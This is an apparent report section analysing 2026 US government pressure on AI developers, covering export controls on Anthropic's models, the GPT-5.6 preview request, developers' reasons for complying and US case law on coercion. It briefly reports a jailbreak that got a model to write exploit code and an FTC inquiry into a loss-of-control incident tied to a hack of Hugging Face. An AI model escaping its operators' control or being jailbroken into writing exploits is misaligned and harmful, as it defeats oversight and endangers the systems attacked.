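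Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not exposed any unusual capability. Several weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government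 to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic, saying that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the danger was what the model as a whole could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic's tests did not address that danger because they covered only what this jailbreak had produced. A written finding would have shown which of the two arguments the government was relying on.

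#### Easing and ending the controls

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

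A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding work. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that finding applies to the old safeguards too, it weakens the factual case for the ban. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its own reports.

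Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing. It would give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would also set aside a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, which relates to the concern about computing power that officials had raised in April.

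Anthropic presented these commitments as voluntary. The formal order therefore ended in the kind of cooperation that officials elsewhere get by asking, but the company agreed while two of its main products were under government control.

### The request over GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been briefing officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut down its models. In late June the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

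Altman told staff about the request that same day. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The April objection was about a model that some companies were already using.

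OpenAI's public announcement on 26 June used milder language than Altman's memo. It said the preview was a response to the government's request and was limited to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". If officials only received the names, they could see who had the model but could not decide who got it, as they could if OpenAI needed their approval for each customer. A source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. Without the text of the request, outsiders can't tell which description is correct.

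The government's reason also came secondhand, from a source who told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of OpenAI's safeguards, not because the administration had decided to be stricter. OpenAI agreed that this was its strongest model for cybersecurity. But it had concluded that GPT-5.6 did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in its own safety policy, and it had used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work across many situations.

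OpenAI also wrote that it had chosen a "phased release" partly because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. Since it gave both this safety reason and the government's request in the same post, an outsider cannot tell how much of the delay the request caused, or whether OpenAI would have held back part of the release anyway.

OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement. It said it did not want this way of granting access to become "the long-term default", and it called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wide release. Altman told staff in a memo that the process was "not our preferred long term model".

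CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July. The next day Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official denied this, called the tests and meetings voluntary, and did not disclose any test results.

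OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told staff to expect a wider release a "couple of weeks later", so the launch was roughly on schedule. That doesn't show whether officials could or would have extended the preview. If the White House's description is correct, OpenAI was free to launch for everyone on 26 June but chose not to.

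### The two June cases compared

The order and the second request overlapped in time and concerned similar abilities, but they left very different records.

| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request over GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acted** | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed it | Two White House offices, according to an unnamed source |
| **Channel** | Phone calls, then a letter to Anthropic's chief executive | Private talks, known through reporters and OpenAI |
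| **Legal basis** | An export regulation and a provision of the 2018 export-control statute | None cited publicly |
| **Starting date** | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | By 24 June, exact date unknown |
| **Stated reason** | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, without supporting facts | Security concerns, according to an unnamed source |
| **Stated penalty** | Civil and criminal penalties | None known |
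| **Who kept access** | Nobody at first, then listed organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| **How it ended** | Letters of 26 and 30 June | A reported go-ahead that the White House denied giving |

The order was easier to challenge, mainly because critics could examine its text. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) compared the letter with the provisions it cited. It noted that the military-intelligence rule is tied to specific countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person worldwide. It also found three opinions on the BIS website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubted that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received the model's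 technology.

Commentators disagreed about whether the order was legally weak. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the text was public, called its likely legal framework "facially plausible" and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". They could debate its legality because the government had acted under a legal power, whether or not a court would have upheld the order.

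The GPT-5.6 request was much harder to challenge. Critics would first have had to establish what officials had said. The government could then have replied, as the White House official did in July, that OpenAI had made its own decision.

But the order was also hard to challenge. BIS can send an is-informed letter in confidence, and the public learned of this one from Axios and Anthropic. The full text became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter contained no facts, so Anthropic could dispute only what it had heard on the phone or guessed. Lutnick imposed, eased and lifted the controls, and no separate official reviewed his decision. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them.

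Both companies objected publicly, Anthropic within hours and OpenAI in its launch announcement. Anthropic had more to lose from waiting for a ruling because the ban kept its newest product off the market, whereas some OpenAI customers were already using GPT-5.6 and a wide release was expected within weeks.

Mayer Brown suggests that, once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, Commerce could have published a formal control in a temporary category of the export list. Other developers could then have checked their models against it. The letter to Anthropic gave them no such standard, and the request to OpenAI gave them even less guidance.

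### Customers, foreign users and rivals

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, employs developers who work remotely from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). In its complaint, Legion said that Anthropic had taken "no independent action" to cut Legion off and had only obeyed the government under threat of enforcement, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports.

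A company that OpenAI left out of its preview would have found that argument much harder to make. OpenAI announced the preview itself and described its own participation as voluntary. The company would have needed evidence that officials had rejected it, and any such evidence was in private communications between the government and OpenAI. It might not have known whether OpenAI had proposed it to them.

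Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. They lost access to the new version because of a dispute between Washington and one company. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Three days after signing the AI executive order, the administration had issued a directive meant to prevent any supplier from switching off an AI system that American forces depend on.

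Foreign organisations also waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5 to return. The 26 June approval covered a set of US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the formal licence requirement had ended, but it was still coordinating with the government over access for its other domestic and international partners.

Rival developers could have gained from the ban. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and for two weeks its competitors could keep selling their best models while its own were offline. But those competitors could also see that the same might happen to them. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios the day after the ban was ordered. An administration official said that any future model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Less than two weeks earlier, the president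 had signed an order disclaiming any such requirement.

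## Why developers comply

A developer might agree to a request that no law requires it to follow because it fears the White House, but officials also offer developers things they want, and some developers share the officials' worries about what a model can do. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied because they see only that the company agreed.

### Sources of leverage

Officials' leverage over developers comes mostly from powers they hold for other purposes, which they could use against a developer that refuses a request. In autumn 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that now manages relations with developers. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition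 and consumer-protection law, and another, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A developer that refuses the task force is therefore refusing people whose agencies can investigate it or stop buying from it.

Government contracts are the simplest source of leverage, since any customer can take its business elsewhere. The Pentagon is a large customer. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) cites Michael's figures that about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million staff use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier. Officials can go further than ending a contract, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A developer that earns little from the government can more easily ignore this kind of pressure.

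Export controls can hurt even a developer with no government contracts, because they can cut off all its customers, as the June order cut off Anthropic's. Officials quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that senior officials spent 24 hours before that order trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Another official told Fox Business that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls. If so, other developers have reason to think that their response to a request matters, as well as how dangerous their model is.

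An investigation takes up a company's money and management time even if it ends without a charge. The Cato Institute cites reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI over a loss-of-control incident that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An inquiry into a hack has an obvious public purpose, and nobody has shown that officials used it to get OpenAI to agree to anything. But while a case is open, the regulator decides how far to investigate and when to stop, which gives the company a reason to avoid other disputes with the government.

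On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. Its founding memorandum makes it the department's main contact with the White House task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. One purpose is to stop different offices from pursuing conflicting cases, which would help companies too. But the arrangement also gives officials who ask developers for cooperation direct contact with the people coordinating cases against those developers.

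Congress is about to become a separate source of pressure. Democrats won both houses in November, and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A developer that privately complies with White House requests may therefore have to explain itself to a hostile committee.

Mergers and permits give officials leverage because a company needs approval by a certain date, and delay alone can ruin a deal. The FTC and the Justice Department review large mergers before they close. In 2025 Ferguson's FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic only if it accepted conditions, including limits on steering advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Developers also need permits for data centres, and Anthropic needs the securities regulator to clear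 its filing before it can sell shares to the public. No 2026 request to an AI developer is known to have involved a merger or a permit.

Officials need no legal power to criticize a developer in public. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, Emil Michael accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex" (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). Customers and investors pay attention partly because such remarks may be a sign of what the government will do next. In October the White House task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

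### Emil Michael's remarks on export controls

Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for its relations with developers. In an October video interview with Amir Efrati and Leo Schwartz of The Information, he said the government could use export controls to keep developers in line (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate With Government*, 19 October).

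*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, when asked, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and pointed to past limits on exporting encryption. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He gave the example of Anthropic, which he said had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

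The phrase about companies that "don't cooperate" comes from The Information's headline and summary. In the quotations that other outlets carried, Michael's condition was narrower. He said the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". The South Korean broadcaster SBS quotes him at greater length in *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, where he talks about technology that could benefit adversaries. On those words alone, he was describing a response to danger, but his example was a company that, in his telling, had said no.

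Anthropic denies that it refused, and no public record of the calls confirms his timing.

The Cato Institute argues that the remarks could amount to jawboning, because companies would be negotiating "voluntary" agreements under the threat of undisclosed sanctions. The remarks came after six companies signed the September accord, so they can't explain that decision, but they could have affected later dealings, such as the December talks on deadlines. In Michael's defence, a public warning that the government will use its legal powers is more open than a private hint. But the regulation behind the June order depends on the risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, not on cooperation with officials.

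#### The promised list of existing laws

On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, Michael told a conference in California that the task force would list the laws and regulations that already apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He had earlier said existing law was more than sufficient. Infobae reports that he based this view on his own reading and on what Ferguson had told him. Michael wanted the list to give Americans confidence in the companies. He said the alternative was "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry".

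A developer that receives a request could check it against such a list of laws. If none of them covered the request, the developer would know that it could legally refuse, though it might still fear losing its contracts.

The two weeks ended on 18 November, and the task force does not appear to have published the list by early December. The nearest equivalent is guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) announced on 3 December, which prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. It covers how prosecutors will treat a company suspected of breaking existing law, a narrower subject than Michael promised to cover.

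Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the DOJ memo "creates no new legal obligations". Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. When deciding whether to bring charges, however, prosecutors will consider whether the company's leaders understood the risks and had suitable controls. They may also give credit for a serious compliance programme, even if it failed to prevent an offence.

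The memo cites the White House accord, which is supposed to be voluntary. A company under investigation could therefore point to the controls it adopted under the accord as evidence that its programme was serious. A company that signed and did nothing would find it harder to persuade prosecutors of this. Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss also encouraged companies to "welcome independent testing" when he announced the guidance. Developers still have no duty to hand over a model, but a record of testing may now help them if something goes wrong.

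### What officials can offer

Early warning of threats is valuable because the government sees attacks on many companies and intercepts communications that no company can. It can tell a developer that a foreign group is copying its model or that criminals have found a way past its safeguards. CNA reported that, at the December meeting on the accord, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A developer in regular contact with officials has a better chance of learning the basis for such an assessment.

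Help that depends on classified information is even harder to get elsewhere. A developer can't find out whether its model reveals secret weapons information unless someone who already knows the secrets checks the answers. A developer that agrees to classified testing learns things about its model that it could not lawfully discover alone.

Developers also want legal protection. If a tested model later causes harm, the company can say that government experts examined it first. It may also want protection from antitrust law, since rivals that agree to slow down together risk being sued for collusion. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration accused them of trying to keep out competitors. Still, a company hoping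 to change officials' minds has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Nvidia's experience suggests that the administration's goodwill can be very valuable, though its value is hard to measure. Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use and also builds models. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues note that Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. That does not prove that the relationship led to the decision, but other companies can compare Nvidia's treatment with Anthropic's.

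### A hypothetical calculation

An example with invented dollar figures shows how a company might weigh a request. The time periods are close to those in the two June cases. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a launch for 14 days, which would cost it $10 million a day, or $140 million in total. If it refuses, officials might force it to withdraw the model for 19 days. Withdrawal would cost $40 million a day, or $760 million in total, because existing customers would lose a service they depend on.

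Let *p* be the developer's own estimate of the probability that refusing leads to withdrawal. The expected cost of refusing is *p* × $760 million, and complying costs $140 million, so complying is cheaper when *p* is greater than 140 ÷ 760, or about 18%. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects refusal to cost $76 million, so it refuses. At 20%, the expected cost is $152 million, so it complies, even though it thinks there is an 80% chance that refusing would not lead to withdrawal.

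Small requests are easier to agree to. If officials asked only for a limited preview that halved the daily cost of delay, complying would cost $70 million and the threshold would fall to about 9%. A 30-day delay at the full daily cost would raise the threshold to about 39%.

Officials can get a developer to comply without threatening it, because *p* is the developer's own estimate of the chance that refusing will lead to punishment. That estimate depends on what the company has seen happen to competitors, what officials have said in public, and how well the company gets on with them. Before June 2026 a developer would probably have put *p* close to zero. The order against Anthropic raised it, so the same polite request became riskier to refuse, even if the official making it did not intend any punishment.

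An official could try to lower *p* by promising in writing that refusal would have no consequences. The promise would be worth most if every agency honoured it, which is uncertain. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet as "fiercely divided" on AI, so a developer may learn little from one office's assurance about what another will do.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. Complying may not remove the risk of withdrawal, in which case the developer should consider how much it lowers the risk. A court might end a withdrawal early. Some sales lost to a delay may return after the launch, but customers who move to a rival may not. Agreeing once may also encourage officials to ask again. A company that is about to sell shares may care more about avoiding one very large loss than about its average loss, so it would comply at a lower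 probability of withdrawal.

The most important omission is the damage a dangerous model could do to other people, most of which would never appear in the developer's accounts. If officials are right about the danger, a delay could be worth far more than $140 million to the public, even when the developer would save money by refusing the request.

### China's regulatory summons

Chinese regulators use a procedure called *yuetan*, usually translated as a regulatory summons or talk, in which officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and demand changes. In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published rules on summoning online news services. Officials must give the reason in advance, at least two of them must attend, and they must keep a record. If the company does not correct the problem, the regulator can fine it, suspend its business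 or revoke its licence.

These rules apply only to news services. The Cybersecurity Law lets officials summon the head of any network operator over a serious security risk, but it does not set out the procedure in as much detail. An AI developer in China therefore knows it could be summoned but has less guidance on how officials should conduct the summons.

The regulator can also put pressure on companies by announcing a summons, which the 2015 rules allow, and it has done so with foreign technology companies too. On 31 July 2025 it disclosed that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese customers had already learned of the regulator's distrust before the regulator had published any finding.

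A Chinese summons is closer to a formal order than an American request is, because the company faces stated penalties if it does not make the changes. But China's 2015 rules require officials to give a reason and keep a record, while Executive Order 14409 requires neither when American officials ask a developer to limit a release. The Chinese regulator also chooses when to expose a company, whereas Americans learned of the GPT-5.6 request from reporters and from OpenAI, which could then say publicly that it disliked the arrangement.

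### Agreement without fear

Developers may also comply because they agree with officials. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected organisations before officials objected to wider access, and OpenAI gave a safety reason of its own for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages. AI companies have been asking Washington for more safety rules as well as an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts their sincerity. SBS reports that Michael compared them to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car instead of stopping it themselves.

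The companies' position makes more sense if each fears that slowing down alone would put it behind its rivals. A government request could then give a worried developer a reason to wait that its investors will accept, as long as officials ask its rivals to wait too.

Compliance can also be profitable. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to barriers that protect established firms from new competitors, and critics see the same danger in the administration's own reviews. A large developer can keep lawyers and engineers in Washington and spread the cost over many customers. It also has more access to officials, which matters because the order leaves them broad discretion, as Just Security argues. But the reviews reportedly cover only the top American models, so for now they delay the largest developers and don't affect most small ones. They would favour large firms more clearly if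 a smaller competitor built a covered model and had to wait longer for its review.

Companies' statements about their motives are weak evidence of why they comply. A developer might call a review productive because it fears the government, or call a delay its own idea because it wants credit for caution. Complaints are more informative because a developer that complains risks annoying officials. OpenAI said it did not want the GPT-5.6 arrangement to become the norm, which suggests that it disagreed with officials on some points, even if it shared their concern about cyberattacks.

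Plans made before a request are better evidence of why a developer complied. If Anthropic held back its planned expansion of Mythos after officials objected in April, it cannot have done so only because it shared their concern, since it had already judged the expansion safe enough. No dated plan for GPT-5.6 is public, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI. If OpenAI had already scheduled a two-week preview for about 20 partners, the government's request changed very little.

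Conflicting requests from two governments offer another test. American developers share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute even though it has little power to punish them, which suggests that they see some value in testing. Anthropic apparently complied when the White House asked it to withhold models from the institute. It may have done so because the American government can do it far more harm than the British government can, or because it accepted Washington's security argument.

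Refusals would be the most useful evidence. If several developers had refused requests without consequence, a low estimate of *p* would be reasonable, and continued compliance would suggest that developers comply out of agreement or self-interest. If contracts ended or investigations opened soon after each refusal, fear would be the better explanation. Researchers would need the date of each request, the reasons officials gave and the company's answer. But a refusal made in a private call usually becomes public only if one side reveals it or the government retaliates, so the known cases probably make refusal look more dangerous than it is.

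## When US courts treat a request as coercion

A developer that complied with an official request out of fear can argue in court that the request was really an order. Most of the law on this point comes from free-speech cases. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from punishing or suppressing speech because officials dislike it. Officials who could not ban a publication have sometimes pressed the company selling it to stop, and judges have had to decide whether the officials persuaded the company or forced it.

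### Persuasion and coercion

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), and the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) is its main modern successor. In *Bantam Books*, a state commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered harmful to young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it reminded the distributor of its duty to recommend prosecutions, added that local police had the lists, and suggested that cooperation would make a referral unnecessary. A police officer then came to check. The distributor stopped circulating the books because it feared a court case.

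The publishers sued, and the commission replied that it had only been advising booksellers of their legal rights. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, finding that the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so its compliance "was not voluntary". The commission's lack of power to punish anyone did not change the result, and the publishers could sue even though the notices had gone to the distributor.

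The 2024 case concerned a much more powerful official, Maria Vullo. She ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which can investigate and fine insurers. Her department had found that insurance sold to members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, broke state law. The NRA alleged that in February 2018 Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and raised other violations unrelated to the NRA. According to the NRA, she said she would be less interested in pursuing those if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. Two months later she sent insurers and banks official letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA.

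The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated Vullo's conduct as ordinary regulation, partly because her letters were even-handed in tone. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Vullo could criticise the NRA as forcefully as she liked and enforce insurance law against its partners, but the NRA had a valid claim if her conduct, taken in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress its speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, so it did not matter which Vullo had made.

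Lower courts commonly use four factors to separate persuasion from coercion, and none of them is decisive alone:

- **Word choice and tone.** The 1963 notices read almost like orders, whereas Vullo's letters only "encouraged" companies to act.
- **Regulatory power.** A company feels less free to ignore an official who has direct authority over it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a local group that gets a stern letter, and would react differently if it came from a federal prosecutor in Manhattan than from an out-of-state school board.
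- **Perceived threat.** Courts look at how the recipient reacted. Minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the investigation had turned the gun issue into a regulatory and legal matter.
- **Stated consequences.** A threat is easier to prove if the official mentioned a penalty, though it can be implicit.

The Congressional Research Service notes that judges admit the line between persuasion and coercion is not always clear and often examine all the circumstances. Officials have the most freedom when they threaten no sanction of any kind. An appeals court in Washington once wrote that it very much doubted whether, without such a threat, criticism or attempts to embarrass a company could violate anyone's First Amendment rights.

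The justices had assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, as courts do at that early stage, so the NRA still had to prove them. The Second Circuit dismissed the suit in 2025 before it could, according to the copy of Wikipedia's article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The judges gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had already made clear that their conduct was illegal. The NRA therefore recovered nothing from Vullo, even though it had won the legal argument at the Supreme Court.

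### Linking the pressure to the harm

The publishers in 1963 could show that particular notices led a distributor to drop particular books, but the plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) could not show a similar link. Federal officials had spent much of the pandemic urging social media platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. Missouri, Louisiana and five users sued, saying this pressure had led platforms to censor them. A trial judge ordered a wide range of officials to stop, an appeals court kept a narrower version of the order, and the Supreme Court threw it out in June 2024 by six votes to three.

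The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. To have standing, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably relieve.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty was proving causation. Each had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. But the platforms had their own rules and reasons to enforce them, and they had begun removing such posts before most of their conversations with officials. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the strongest case of the five users, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the health agencies.

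The plaintiffs also sought an order covering officials' future conduct, so they had to show that the harm would probably recur. By the time Hines sued in 2022, the intense contacts between officials and platforms in the previous year had largely died down. And an order against officials would not restore anyone's posts if the platforms chose to keep their rules.

Finally, the users argued that they had a right to hear what other people would have posted. The U.S. Supreme Court called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over the censorship of a stranger, and it said a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker.

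The case returned to the trial court and ended in a settlement on 23 March 2026. *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the court-approved decree is narrow. It binds the Surgeon General and two agencies, protects only the plaintiffs' own speech, and applies to five social media platforms. Those officials may not threaten the platforms with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to get that speech removed. They may still tell a platform that a post is false, as *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (Scarcella, 2026) also reports.

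The government did not admit in the decree that officials had coerced anyone. DiResta argues that by 2026 the two sides wanted the same result, because the Trump administration was eager to condemn its predecessor. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, and said that unlawful coercion of social media companies "has no place in our country". An AI developer can cite that statement, but it can't enforce either settlement.

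### Requests and final agency action

A developer could also sue without making a free speech claim, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions as unlawful or arbitrary. But courts can normally review only final agency actions. An action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. A request seems to fail the second condition, because a developer that ignores it has broken no law.

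However, the label on a government statement does not decide how judges treat it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether a social media post was final agency action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers conceded that he had no authority to order this and argued that he therefore could not have meant it literally. Lin held that the post was final because Hegseth had stated a settled position and demanded immediate compliance, and the Pentagon could quietly stop hiring contractors that disobeyed. She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an order unreviewable, courts could never strike down the orders that most exceeded an agency's power.

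She relied partly on an earlier case about an Environmental Protection Agency press release. The agency had announced that it would not consider certain studies on human subjects when judging pesticide safety. An appeals court treated the announcement as a binding rule because pesticide makers could no longer rely on those studies.

The same ruling shows the exception's limits. President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Eight civilian agencies issued orders to do so, and Lin found those orders final. Five others, including the Commerce Department and NASA, had taken only interim steps, and Anthropic could not show that they had finished deciding. Officials who ask a developer to wait while they study its model could likewise argue that they have not made a final decision.

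Constitutional claims offer a second way around the problem, because a court can stop federal officials from violating the Constitution without first finding a final agency action. A plaintiff can also use such a claim to challenge instructions from the President, who is not an agency. Lin directed the order at the agencies that carried out Trump's instruction.

A third argument is that officials had no legal power to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court used that reasoning to undo President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The argument rarely succeeds, and it was the one major claim that Anthropic lost before Lin. She found that the company had cited too little law to show that Trump had clearly exceeded his powers.

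A formal order is not always easier for courts to review than an informal request. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company fighting an order like the one on Fable 5 has to argue mainly that the order is unconstitutional or that the government lacked the power to issue it.

### A lawsuit over the GPT-5.6 request

Nobody is known to have sued over the request that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and such a suit would probably fail.

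OpenAI would be the most natural plaintiff. It received the request itself, so it would not have to trace its harm through another company's choices, as the *Murthy* plaintiffs did. But it would have to show that the request caused the limited release, even though it had publicly given safety as the reason.

A company left out of the preview would have a harder time, because it would need proof that officials, not OpenAI, had rejected it. Ordinary users would have the weakest case. They could say they had lost access to a useful tool, but OpenAI had not yet sold it to them, and millions of others could say the same.

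The plaintiff would have to challenge a request whose text nobody has published. The request came from two White House offices, and the APA covers agencies. Courts do not count presidential staff as an agency if their only job is to advise and assist the President, so the two sides would probably first argue over whether each office qualifies.

The plaintiff would then need to show that the request was an order in practice. The four factors point in different directions:

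| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tone** | A source said officials cautioned OpenAI against release without approval | No wording is public |
| **Regulatory power** | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Altman 12 days after imposing controls on Anthropic | The two offices that made the request do not license AI models |
| **Perceived threat** | Altman's memo spoke of government approval | OpenAI objected in public and gave its own safety reason |
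| **Stated consequences** | None known | A White House official said no permission was required |

Lutnick's part in the talks is the plaintiff's best evidence. He had just shown that he could take a competitor's models off the market, and under *Vullo*, judges should consider an official's words in light of that official's power. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the NRA could describe a specific bargain made at a specific meeting.

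If a judge accepted that the request was binding, the plaintiff would have a strong argument that it was unlawful, since no statute gave officials power to hold back a model's release. The government's best defence would therefore be that it had ordered nothing and that OpenAI had always been free to launch. Even if that defence succeeded, it would have some value to developers, because the government's lawyers would have told a court on the record that a developer may say no. They made a comparable concession in the Anthropic case, admitting that Hegseth could not ban his contractors from dealing with the company.

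Under the *Vullo* test, a First Amendment claim would also have to show that the threat was meant to punish or suppress speech. A security official who delays a model's release because the model can write cyberattacks is not obviously trying to do either.

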